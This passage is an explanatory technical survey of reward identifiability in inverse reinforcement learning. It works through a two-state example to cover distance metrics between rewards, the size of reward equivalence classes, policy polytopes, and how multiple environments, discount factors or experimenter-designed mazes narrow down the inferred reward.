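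Estimated distances can also be much too large. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, this time without halving, so the scale ran from 0 to 2. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an additional, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but nobody could tell from an estimate of 0.90 that two rewards were equivalent. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. A sensible precaution is to shape one of the rewards with a random potential and estimate its distance from the original. Distances no larger than that are indistinguishable from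 zero.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances particularly for data sets that contain the true rewards. An observer trying to work out what a designer rewarded doesn't have the true reward and can only compare candidates. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This works only if the methods could have disagreed. Methods that all learn from one agent's optimal behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that make that behaviour optimal. If they also favour similar rewards, they could all return C when the designer wrote A.

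## Measuring how large an equivalence class is

Infinitely many rewards, including A and C, make it best to move when left and stay when right, so counting members doesn't help measure the size of an equivalence class. Three other measures are in use. The dimension of a class is the number of independent ways to change a reward without leaving the class. Its share is the probability that a randomly drawn reward belongs to it, which determines how much an observer learns from finding out that the true reward is in the class. Its diameter is the largest distance between two members, which limits how badly an observer can go wrong by picking the wrong one. These measures can differ widely, and some classes have hundreds of dimensions but a diameter of zero.

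### Dimension

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $n^2k$ numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The table shows how many of these numbers each kind of change leaves free.

| | Formula | 2 states, 2 actions | 10 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers in the reward | $n^2k$ | 8 | 400 |
| Free through next-state redistribution | $nk(n-1)$ | 4 | 360 |
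| Free through potential shaping | $n$ | 2 | 10 |
| Free through positive scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left over to fix the policy ordering | $n(k-1)-1$ | 1 | 29 |

Redistribution has to preserve one average for each state and action, so $n-1$ of the $n$ numbers behind that average are free. Shaping has one potential per state. The two counts can be added only if the two kinds of change don't overlap, and Skalse proves that they don't. Redistribution leaves every state's value unchanged, while shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so a change of both kinds would require every potential to be zero.

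With 10 states and 4 actions, 371 of the reward's 400 degrees of freedom have no effect on the policy ordering. If the environment is deterministic, 360 of these are values for transitions that never happen. A reward written as a function of state and action alone has only 40 degrees of freedom, of which 11 are free because of shaping and scaling. The number that affect the ordering is 29 in both cases, which makes it a more useful figure to quote than the free fraction, which drops from 93 to 28 per cent.

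A Boltzmann-rational policy also reveals the scale if the observer knows $\beta$, so it leaves 370 dimensions free. An optimal policy with no ties leaves all 400 free, because a small enough change to any of the 400 numbers, in either direction, keeps every best action best. Two actions tie for best only if their values are exactly equal, and each such equality removes one dimension. If all four actions tie in all ten states, there are 30 equalities and 370 dimensions remain.

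### Policies as points

The same count comes out of the geometry of policies. For each state and action, take the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step $t$, discount it, and add up over all steps:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

These $nk$ numbers are the occupancy measure of the policy. Its score is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

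where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward over next states. Each policy is now a point, and each reward is a linear function on those points. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the points fill a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, that its corners are deterministic policies, and that it lies in a space of $n(k-1)$ dimensions.

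It doesn't have the full $nk$ dimensions because an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. For every state $j$,

$$\sum_a\eta^\pi(j,a)=\mu_0(j)+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\tau(j\mid s,a)\,\eta^\pi(s,a).$$

Moving the left-hand side across gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\left[\gamma\,\tau(j\mid s,a)-\mathbf{1}(s=j)\right]=-\mu_0(j),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(s=j)$ is 1 if $s$ is $j$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the average shaping term for a potential of 1 in state $j$ and 0 everywhere else. The equation therefore means that this shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount, $-\mu_0(j)$. The $n$ directions in which policies cannot vary are exactly the $n$ directions in which shaping can change the reward for free.

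The two-state world has four occupancy numbers and two such equations, so the possible occupancies form a two-dimensional polygon. This is the four-sided region from the comparison of rewards, where a policy $(p,q)$ scores $px+qy$ under a reward $(x,y)$. Rewards A and B are both $(1,-2)$, C is $(1,-0.6)$ and the arrival reward is $(2,-2)$. Scaling a reward changes only the length of the pair, so its angle alone determines the ordering of policies.

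### One region for each optimal policy

The optimal policy is the corner of the polygon that lies farthest in the direction of the reward. If the reward turns slightly, that corner usually remains the farthest. When the reward becomes perpendicular to an edge, both ends of the edge tie, and if the reward turns further, the optimum jumps to the other end. Karwowski and colleagues show such jumps in a world of the same size, where the resulting policy at some point moves to a different corner as a proxy reward turns away from the true one.

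The rewards with a given unique optimal policy therefore form a cone, which in the plane is a sector between two rays.

| Policy | Score | Uniquely optimal when | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| move when left, stay when right | $0.5x$ | $x>0$ and $y<-0.5x$ | 63.4° |
| always stay | $0$ | $x<0$ and $y<0$ | 90° |
| always move | $x+y$ | $y>-0.5x$ and $x>-0.5y$ | 143.1° |
| stay when left, move when right | $0.5y$ | $y>0$ and $x<-0.5y$ | 63.4° |

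The first row comes from comparing scores. Moving when left and staying when right beats always staying if $0.5x>0$, and beats always moving if $0.5x>x+y$, or equivalently $y<-0.5x$. When both conditions hold, it also beats the fourth policy. The sector where it is best runs from straight down to the ray $y=-0.5x$, which is $\arctan 0.5$, or 26.6°, below the horizontal axis, so it spans $90-26.6=63.4$ degrees. The sector for the last row is its mirror image. Always staying is best in a quarter of the plane, and always moving is best in the remaining 143.1°.

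Rewards A, B, C and the arrival reward are all in the first sector. C is only 4.4° from the edge. If C gave −0.4 for leaving the right instead of −0.6, always moving would be optimal.

In larger worlds, the sectors become cones with flat sides. A policy is optimal if no action has a higher Q-value than the state's value under that policy, and these conditions are linear in the reward. There is one condition for each action the policy doesn't take, so 10 states and 4 actions give 30. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use these conditions to list every policy that is optimal under some reward in a bounded set of candidates. Their algorithm starts from any candidate, solves for its optimal policy and computes the conditions. For each condition, it searches for a candidate that violates only that one. Such a reward lies just across one side of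 the cone, and the algorithm solves for the optimal policy there too. It stops when no crossing leads to a new policy. From reward A, the two crossings lead to always staying and always moving, and either of those leads to the fourth policy.

There are at most $k^n$ cones, because there are $k^n$ deterministic policies, and exactly $k^n$ if the reward may be any function of state and action. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, using much the same construction as Cao and colleagues. For a given policy, they assign a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 to every action it never takes. The policy is optimal because it scores 0 and no policy can score higher. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, because every other policy earns −1 in some state. For the policy of moving when left and staying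 when right, this construction gives the arrival reward with 1 subtracted from every step.

Saying that an agent is optimal for some reward is therefore uninformative, because this is true of every agent. An observer learns something only from which rewards the agent's behaviour rules out.

### How many bits an optimal policy carries

An observer who learns the optimal policy learns which of at most $k^n$ regions contains the reward. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. On average, the policy carries at most

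$$\log_2 k^n=n\log_2 k$$

bits about the reward. That is 2 bits in the two-state world and 20 bits with 10 states and 4 actions. For comparison, writing down 29 numbers between 0 and 1 to three decimal places takes about 290 bits.

The policy reaches the maximum only if all the regions are equally likely. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the reward but not the transition dynamics. They prove that if all dynamics are equally likely beforehand, an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly $n\log_2 k$ bits about the environment, for any non-constant reward that depends on the state. In their proof, swapping the transition probabilities of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another policy is. The swap preserves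 volume, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments.

The swap doesn't work for rewards in a fixed environment, because exchanging the rewards for staying and moving doesn't exchange where those actions lead. The regions can therefore have unequal shares. If every angle in the $(x,y)$ plane is equally likely, always moving is optimal for 40 per cent of rewards, always staying for 25 per cent, and each of the other two policies for 18 per cent. Observing the optimal policy then gives 1.91 bits on average. A single observation can give more than the limit on the average, because unlikely policies are more informative. Moving when on the left and staying when on the right gives 2.5 bits, while always moving gives only 1.3.

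### Why the shares depend on the prior

We obtained the pair $(x,y)$ by arbitrarily choosing to make staying worth zero. We could instead shape every reward so that moving is worth zero and use the two rewards for staying as coordinates. This changes the polygon's shape and angles. Its corners are then at $(0,0)$ for always moving, $(1,1)$ for always staying, and $(0,1.5)$ and $(1.5,0)$ for the other two policies. We could also represent each reward by its shortest equivalent, as the standard STARC metric does.

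| Policy | Staying worth zero | Moving worth zero | Shortest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| move when left, stay when right | 63.4° | 116.6° | 102.6° |
| always stay | 90° | 36.9° | 48.2° |
| always move | 143.1° | 90° | 106.6° |
| stay when left, move when right | 63.4° | 116.6° | 102.6° |

Every reward has the same optimal policy in all three columns, so the boundaries between the regions haven't moved. The columns differ in what "equally likely" means, because a uniform spread of angles in one set of coordinates is uneven in another. Harwood and colleagues point out that mutual information, the average number of bits one thing carries about another, doesn't depend on coordinates. This is true once somebody has fixed a prior, a probability distribution over rewards held before seeing the data. Choosing coordinates and then calling the angles uniform implicitly chooses that prior.

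The shares in the last column are correct if the designer draws each of the four rewards independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Few designers choose rewards this way. If they instead give a reward of 1 for one of the four possible transitions, chosen at random, and 0 for the others, then moving when left and staying when right is optimal only under reward A, so seeing this policy identifies the reward completely. Always moving is optimal under two of the four rewards, and always staying is optimal under none.

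Skalse suggests handling such beliefs by considering only a set of likely rewards, such as sparse or simple ones. This restriction can make a class smaller but never larger. Any guarantee that holds on the set holds with at least the probability that the true reward belongs to it. Most of the narrowing in the example comes from the assumption about the designer, which the behaviour can't confirm.

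### Rankings that no reward can produce

An observer might know how the deterministic policies rank without knowing how all policies, including random ones, rank. Skalse, Howe and colleagues examined an environment identical to the two-state world, including its discount factor and starting probabilities. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but a computer search found that rewards can produce only 12 of these rankings.

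Two policies tie when the reward is perpendicular to the line joining their points on the polygon. Four points make six pairs, and here the six joining lines all have different directions. The rewards that produce ties therefore lie on six lines through the origin, which cut the plane into twelve sectors with one ranking each. Moving when left and staying when right is optimal in three of these sectors, always staying in two, always moving in four, and the remaining policy in three.

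Reward C is inside a sector, while reward A is on a border because it gives a score of 0 to both the policy that always moves and the policy that stays when left and moves when right. A's ranking is unusually informative because only rewards equivalent to A produce this ranking with this tie.

The restriction to 12 rankings also follows from an equation between the scores. Write $J_{SM}$ for the policy that stays when left and moves when right, and similarly for the others. For every reward,

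$$J_{MM}=2J_{MS}+2J_{SM}-3J_{SS}.$$

Under reward A this is $2\times1.5+2\times0-3\times1=0$, as it should be. Three scores determine the fourth. If three are equal, the fourth is equal too, as Skalse and colleagues also found in their search. Far more scores are redundant in larger worlds. With 10 states and 4 actions, the scores of 31 suitably chosen policies determine those of all 1,048,576 deterministic ones, provided the agent can reach every state.

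Some objectives therefore have no reward function. Suppose a designer wants the robot to do the same thing in both states and doesn't much care which action it is. This designer ranks always staying and always moving above the other two policies. But if $J_{MS}$ and $J_{SM}$ are both below $J_{SS}$, the equation puts $J_{MM}$ below both of them, so no choice of the four rewards gives this ranking. Whatever reward the designer settles for, an observer who searches its equivalence class won't find the designer's objective there. A larger state description, such as one that records the robot's previous action, could make the objective expressible.

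Two rewards that order some policies oppositely may still not reverse any pair within a small set. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same occupancy measure, another reward ranks the set differently without reversing any pair or tying all the policies. For reward B, one such reward gives −1.5 instead of −2 for leaving the right. This breaks the tie for last place among the four deterministic policies and leaves the rest of their ranking unchanged. Someone who is sure that training can end only in one of those four could accept either reward. If policies may be random, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

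### Diameter

A class with 370 dimensions is harmless for many purposes if all its members order policies the same way. To check this, Skalse measures the class's diameter, which is the largest STARC distance between any two members. This distance is 0 when two members order policies the same way and 1 when their orderings are opposite. (Strictly, the diameter is the smallest number that no distance exceeds, since distances may approach a maximum without reaching it.) A data source produces one class for each thing the observer might see, so Skalse distinguishes the largest diameter among these classes from the smallest.

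For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising policies, the largest and smallest diameters are both zero in the environment where the observer collected the data, because the rewards that remain possible differ only by shaping and redistribution, which the distance ignores. For optimal policies, the smallest diameter is zero, but the largest is not unless there is just one state with two actions, where knowing the better action settles the whole ordering. The diameter is zero, for example, when all actions tie everywhere, because all policies then have the same score. It is also zero with one state and three actions if two of the actions tie for best. Skalse doesn't calculate the largest diameter but expects it to be "quite large" in typical cases.

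For the two-state world, we can calculate the diameter from the angles already worked out. Half the distance between two unit arrows at an angle $\theta$ is $\sin(\theta/2)$. With the shortest equivalents, the region for moving when left and staying when right spans 102.6°, so its diameter is $\sin 51.3°=0.78$.

| What the observer knows | Free dimensions out of 8 | Diameter |
|---|---|---|
| The Q-function | 4 | 0 |
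| A Boltzmann-rational policy | 6 | 0 |
| The ordering of all policies | 7 | 0 |
| How the four deterministic policies rank under C | 8 | 0.31 |
| Always staying is optimal | 8 | 0.41 |
| Moving when left and staying when right is optimal | 8 | 0.78 |
| Always moving is optimal | 8 | 0.80 |

Dimension doesn't distinguish between the last four rows, and diameter doesn't distinguish between the first three. The 0.78 comes from pairs of rewards at opposite edges of the region. Under one reward, staying on the left is almost as good as moving, and leaving the right is a serious mistake. Under the other, staying on the left is the serious mistake, and leaving the right hardly matters. Rewards A and C, at a distance of 0.54, differ in the same way, but less.

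With more actions, two rewards can disagree almost completely even if they agree on the best one. In a single state with eleven actions, for example, the first reward might rate five of the other actions almost as good as the best and the remaining five as bad, while the second reverses the two groups. The distance between these rewards approaches 0.96.

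## Narrowing the class with more environments and discount factors

Potential shaping is harmless only at the discount factor that appears in its formula. Suppose we shape reward A with a potential of 4 on the right and a discount factor of 0.5. The resulting reward D gives 2 for moving right, −1 for staying on the right, −4 for moving left and 0 for staying on the left. At a discount factor of 0.5, D ranks all policies exactly as A does. At 0.9, D's optimal policy is the opposite of A's in both states, because under D staying on the left is worth 0 and moving right −1.6, while moving left is worth −4 and staying on the right −4.6.

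Rewriting the shaping term shows why:

$$0.5\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\left[0.9\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right]-0.4\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term does not affect the policy ordering at a discount factor of 0.9, so D is equivalent there to reward A with a penalty of $0.4\times4=1.6$ for every step that ends on the right. This is more than the reward of 1 that A gives for staying on the right. The penalty grows with the discount factor. For discount factors up to 2/3, A's optimal policy is still optimal under D. Between 2/3 and 3/4, the optimal policy under D is always to stay, and above 3/4 it is to go left and stay there.

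An observer who has watched agents with only one discount factor can't tell A from D, but watching agents with a second discount factor makes the difference clear. The table shows how entropy-maximising agents with $\lambda=1$ behave.

| Discount factor | Behaviour | Reward A | Reward D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stays when on the left | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | leaves when on the right | 21% | 21% |
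| 0.9 | stays when on the left | 33% | 79% |
| 0.9 | leaves when on the right | 16% | 58% |

### Two agents with the same reward

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider two entropy-maximising agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors, different transition dynamics or both. The reward depends only on the state and action, and the observer knows $\lambda$. If two candidate rewards both fit both agents, their difference has to be a shaping term in each agent's setting. There must then be functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ for which, in every state and for every action,

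$$w(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[w(s')]=\tilde w(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[\tilde w(s')].$$

Cao and colleagues call the two settings value-distinguishing if this equation forces $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant. The candidates then differ only by a constant.

In the two-state world with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the equation for staying in either state is $0.5w=0.1\tilde w$, so $\tilde w=5w$. Substituting this into the equation for moving right gives $w_L-0.5w_R=5w_L-4.5w_R$, so $w_L=w_R$. The two agents together therefore determine all four rewards up to one constant.

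The condition is awkward to check in a larger world. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test on a matrix. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and stack one row of blocks for each action:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}$$

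With $n$ states, this matrix has $2n$ columns, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is $2n-1$. The rank cannot reach $2n$ because no behaviour in this setting determines the constant. A similar test works for three or more agents.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test becomes simpler. Subtract each action's transition table from that of the first action and stack the differences. The rank must be $n-1$, whatever the two discount factors are. For staying and moving in the two-state world, the difference is

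$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, so the world passes.

The test fails whenever part of the state is beyond the agent's control. Suppose the state also records the weather, which changes independently of the agent and everything else in the world. A designer could add 5 to the reward on every rainy day without changing any agent's behavior, because no policy brings more rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such a world no number of experts can identify the reward, even if the weather follows a different pattern in each expert's environment. The ambiguity is harmless if the reward is only used to find a good policy for another world with uncontrollable weather, but the rain bonus would matter to an agent that could seed clouds. For cases where the goal is a good policy in a new environment, Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition, under which any reward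 that fits two experts also produces an optimal policy in a given third environment.

Passing the test guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. With discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51, the two-state world still passes, but the charge that separates D from A is only 0.04 per step. The second agent stays on the left 41.2 per cent of the time under A and 42.3 per cent under D, and telling these rates apart would take thousands of visits. Small random errors in estimated transition tables can also raise a matrix's rank and make a failing world pass. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the equations are to having extra solutions, which they measure by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank test for estimated tables.

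It also helps to know the form of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer has to find only the weights, which is easier with fewer features. Rolland and colleagues show that the observer may be able to recover even the constant if no combination of the features produces a constant reward.

### Deadlines and rewards that change

One agent in one environment can be enough to narrow the class if the agent has a deadline and plans for it. Its last action depends only on immediate rewards, while its earlier actions also depend on what comes later, so an observer can compare these actions to separate immediate rewards from later ones. This requires the reward function to be the same at every step and the observer to know what the agent receives at the end.

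Suppose an entropy-maximising agent with reward A starts on the left and takes two steps before the episode ends. On its last step, it chooses evenly between the two actions if it is on the left, and stays 73 per cent of the time if it is on the right. The observer learns that the two actions on the left have equal rewards and that staying on the right gives 1 more than leaving. On its first step, the agent stays on the left 42 per cent of the time. This shows that being on the right for the last step is worth 0.62 more than being on the left, which links the rewards in the two states and leaves only a constant undetermined. For deterministic worlds, Cao and colleagues prove that $d+1$ steps are enough if the agent can stay put in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps. An agent trained to act the same way however much time remains would not provide this information.

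A deadline no longer helps if the designer may change the reward from step to step. Over ten steps in the two-state world, such a reward has 40 numbers and the policy determines only 20. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the choice with two assumptions about which rewards are likely. The first is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, and then starts another. They prove that it finds, in polynomial time, a reward with the fewest possible changes. The second is that the reward at each step is a weighted combination of the same few unknown features, with weights that vary over time. Finding the smallest number of features is much harder, so they use a convex approximation. Both methods return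 the simplest reward that fits. If the designer changed the reward more often than the behaviour requires, the result will be wrong even though it fits the data perfectly.

### Designing environments to reveal the reward

An experimenter who can build environments can narrow down the reward further than an observer limited to the agents available. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state it enters. They distinguish experimental unidentifiability, which further experiments could remove, from representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove because the candidate rewards make the same policies optimal in every environment. They prove that the only representational unidentifiability in this setting comes from positive scaling and constant shifts.

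In one published example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a location x. Another location, y, might also carry a reward, but if y lies on a shortest route to x, the agent could pass through y whether or not there is a reward there. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays, y must be rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ times as much as x.

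Amin and Singh turn this idea into an algorithm for an experimenter who can impose any dynamics. First the experimenter pairs up the states. From each state in a pair, one action stays put and the other leads to its partner, so the agent's choices show which of the two it prefers. A single experiment can test every pair at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable. Every other state offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Each choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below

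$$\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max},$$

and the experimenter halves the range for $\alpha$ each time, in all states in parallel. This is the lottery method of measuring utility, with environments in place of questions.

The number of experiments grows with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the precision as a fraction of the reward range. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest.

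In practice, experimenters can rarely impose any dynamics they like. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh recommend always choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. They prove that this comes close to the best guarantee any strategy could give, though it may need more experiments by a logarithmic factor. They tested the approach on a ten-by-ten grid where the experimenter could only place walls. One location had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the observer saw the optimal policy in only one maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and selection rule had an average largest error above 5.

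In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also let the experimenter add a known reward to the hidden one. Each state offers a choice between staying and going to a reference state, and the experimenter adjusts the added reward until the demonstrator's choice flips. If the hidden rewards are between −1 and 1, eight demonstrations are enough to locate all of them to within an interval narrower than 0.01, however many states there are. The known reward also provides a unit of measurement, so the hidden reward's scale is no longer ambiguous.

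In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare environments and kinds of feedback together. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and measure the volume of the region of weights that still fit the feedback. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, they consider corrections, in which a person improves on the agent's trajectory, and emergency stops, in which a person halts it. With five queries in a small maze, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

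Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback from one maze can leave ambiguity about the reward that a second maze can remove. This happens whenever the second maze allows feature differences that no pair of trajectories in the first can produce. Their algorithm therefore chooses mazes before it chooses queries. They tested it on ten sets of 50 mazes with the same reward but different layouts, kept 10 mazes in each set for evaluation, and averaged the results across the sets.

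| Feedback | Mazes used, plain grid | Mazes used, grid with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 |

Agents trained on the inferred rewards lost nothing in the evaluation mazes of the plain grid and almost nothing in those of the grid with lava. The same number of randomly chosen queries gave worse results in both. These results come from a teacher who knows the true reward and chooses mazes to convey it. An observer trying to discover the reward would have to choose without that knowledge and would probably need more mazes. The lava reward also had only four features, which leaves far less room for ambiguity than a reward with a separate number for each transition.

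A reinforcement learner in training has less control than any of these experimenters. It chooses its actions, but somebody else sets the dynamics, the discount factor and the tasks, usually to get a job done rather than to reveal the reward. Amin and colleagues also analyse a learner that takes tasks as they come and sees a demonstration whenever its policy is worse than the best by more than $\varepsilon$. They can't guarantee that it ever identifies the reward, because the same task might keep recurring, but they do limit its mistakes to a number that grows with $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is one less than the number of states. The learner can therefore come to act acceptably while many rewards remain possible.

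### What remains after every experiment

Even with complete control over the dynamics, an experimenter can't determine the scale of an optimal agent's reward from its behavior alone. Determining the scale requires an outside reference, such as an added reward of known size or a known level of noise in the agent's choices.

An additive constant also remains undetermined, because Amin and Singh's environments never end. An action that ends the process, like the exit from the left-hand state in the earlier example, could reveal it.

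The third possibility is that the agent has a constant reward, so it is indifferent and just happens to behave exactly like an agent that wants to reach x. Amin and Singh show that the zero reward remains compatible with the data after any sequence of experiments, so they require an algorithm to identify the reward only if it isn't constant. Such a coincidence is logically possible but unlikely in practice. In the two-state world, an indifferent agent that chose at random between two actions in each state would match a particular policy one time in four, and would match in all ten of ten independent experiments about once in a million. An entropy-maximising agent with a constant reward would choose all actions equally often, which an observer would soon notice.

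### Why a small change of environment can ruin an inferred reward

Skalse reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about an observer who infers a reward from behaviour under one set of dynamics and uses it under another. If the reward may depend on the next state, the class of possible rewards has a STARC diameter of 1, the maximum, under the new dynamics. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising policies, and however small the change in dynamics is, even if it affects only one state. It also holds for every class, so a true reward with a convenient form doesn't help unless the observer also rules out the candidates that lack it.

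Next-state redistribution is responsible. Suppose an attempt to move right succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Add 1,000 to the reward for each success and subtract 4,000 for each failure. The average change is $0.8\times1000-0.2\times4000=0$, so nobody can detect it from behaviour. If the success rate falls to 79 per cent, the average becomes

$$0.79\times1000-0.21\times4000=-50,$$

and an agent trained on this reward would never try to move right. Another member of the class has the signs reversed and gives the agent an average of 50 for each attempt. Larger amounts bring the two orderings as close to opposite as one likes.

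The theorem depends on rewards of unlimited size. If the observer knows that every reward is between -10 and 10, redistributing the rewards for this action can change its average by at most 0.125 when the success rate drops to 79 per cent, which is too little to change the optimal policy under reward A. An observer with good reason to think the designer used small rewards can therefore expect an inferred reward to remain reliable after small changes to the environment, but not after large ones.

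Skalse proves the same result for a change of discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. Reward D is a mild example. If its potential on the right were 400 instead of 4, even changing the discount factor from 0.50 to 0.51 would reverse the optimal policy.

Skalse's theorem is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result. The theorem concerns an observer who has data from one discount factor and wants to use the reward at another, whereas Cao and colleagues' result concerns an observer who has data from both. Because A and D differ at 0.9, transfer from 0.5 is unsafe and data from 0.9 is informative.

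### What the reward is allowed to depend on

For changes of dynamics, the two sides also assume different kinds of reward. Cao, Rolland and their colleagues use rewards that depend on the state and action, while Amin and Singh use rewards that depend only on the state. In these narrower spaces, no two rewards differ by redistribution alone, and Skalse notes that his theorem on changed dynamics does not apply there.

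Even so, one environment may not be enough. Shaping reward A with a potential of −40 on the right gives −20 for moving right, 21 for staying there, 40 for leaving and 0 for staying on the left. When moves always succeed, the shaped reward is equivalent to A. If each move succeeds only 80 per cent of the time and these amounts still apply to every attempt, the optimal policy under the shaped reward is to stay on the left and leave the right. Data from both environments would therefore exclude it.

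The number of environments needed depends on the reward space. In the two-state world, a reward on states and actions has four numbers, one of which is a constthat can't be inferred from behaviour. Each noisy policy supplies two numbers, so two environments can determine the other three. If the reward may also depend on the next state and moves can fail, it has eight numbers. With a fixed discount factor, shaping leaves two of these undetermined, so at least three environments are needed to determine the other six. Adding environments with different dynamics cannot remove the ambiguity from shaping. Skalse proves that two rewards order policies the same way under all possible dynamics if and only if they differ by shaping and positive scaling.

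Assuming that reward depends only on the state and action is reasonable when the designer rewards or penalizes decisions, such as by counting the fuel an action burns or the price of a purchase, but poor when the designer rewards results, such as winning a game. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each successful move to the right. An attempt then earns 1 on average in an environment where moves always succeed, and 0.8 in one where they succeed 80 per cent of the time. The same state and action have different average rewards in the two environments, which violates the assumption.

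The observer may be able to detect this. In the two-state world, two environments give four numbers for three unknowns, which leaves one number as a consistency check. In the example just given, the check fails because no reward on states and actions fits both agents.

Amin and Singh's assumption suits results that the final state fully describes, but it is stricter than it looks. In the two-state world, it leaves open only whether the right is better than the left. It rules out reward A, which is given for staying on the right but not for arriving there. An observer who makes this assumption and sees an optimal agent trained on A would infer the arrival reward, and the agent's behaviour in that world would not reveal the mistake.

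### Choosing a reward when the class cannot be narrowed

Often there is no second environment, and someone has to act on the data available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward to use in that case. They call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set. For any intended use, they define $d(r;r')$ as the error from using $r$ when the true reward is $r'$, and recommend the reward whose worst error over the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ is smallest:

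$$\hat r\in\arg\min_{r}\;\max_{r'\in\mathcal{F}}\;d(r;r').$$

Geometrically, this is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set, known as its Chebyshev centre.

Suppose an observer has narrowed the reward to A or C and wants to know how much better always staying is than always moving. The answer is 1 under A and −0.4 under C. An observer who picks one of these rewards could be wrong by 1.4, but averaging the two gives 0.3, which is wrong by at most 0.7.

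The reward with the smallest worst-case error may be one that the data have already excluded. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, and an observer wants to predict the driver's speed on a day with time to spare. Two rewards are feasible. If the driver always drives fast, the speed will be 100, and if the driver does so only when late, it will be 50. A reward that predicts 75 is certainly wrong, but only by 25, whereas either feasible reward could be wrong by 50.

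If the error measure is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, this method can at best halve the worst-case error compared with an unlucky choice from the feasible set. When the reward will be used for planning, the method can sometimes remove the error entirely. Suppose one feasible reward makes plans 1 and 2 optimal and another makes plans 2 and 3 optimal. An agent trained on the first might choose plan 1, which could be bad under the second. A reward that makes only plan 2 optimal avoids this problem, because plan 2 is optimal under both feasible rewards.

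Lazzati and Metelli also give algorithms that estimate how much better one policy is than another. The algorithms find the largest and smallest differences any feasible reward allows and return the midpoint. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* develops the same worst-case approach into Rob-ReL, an algorithm that also compares two policies.

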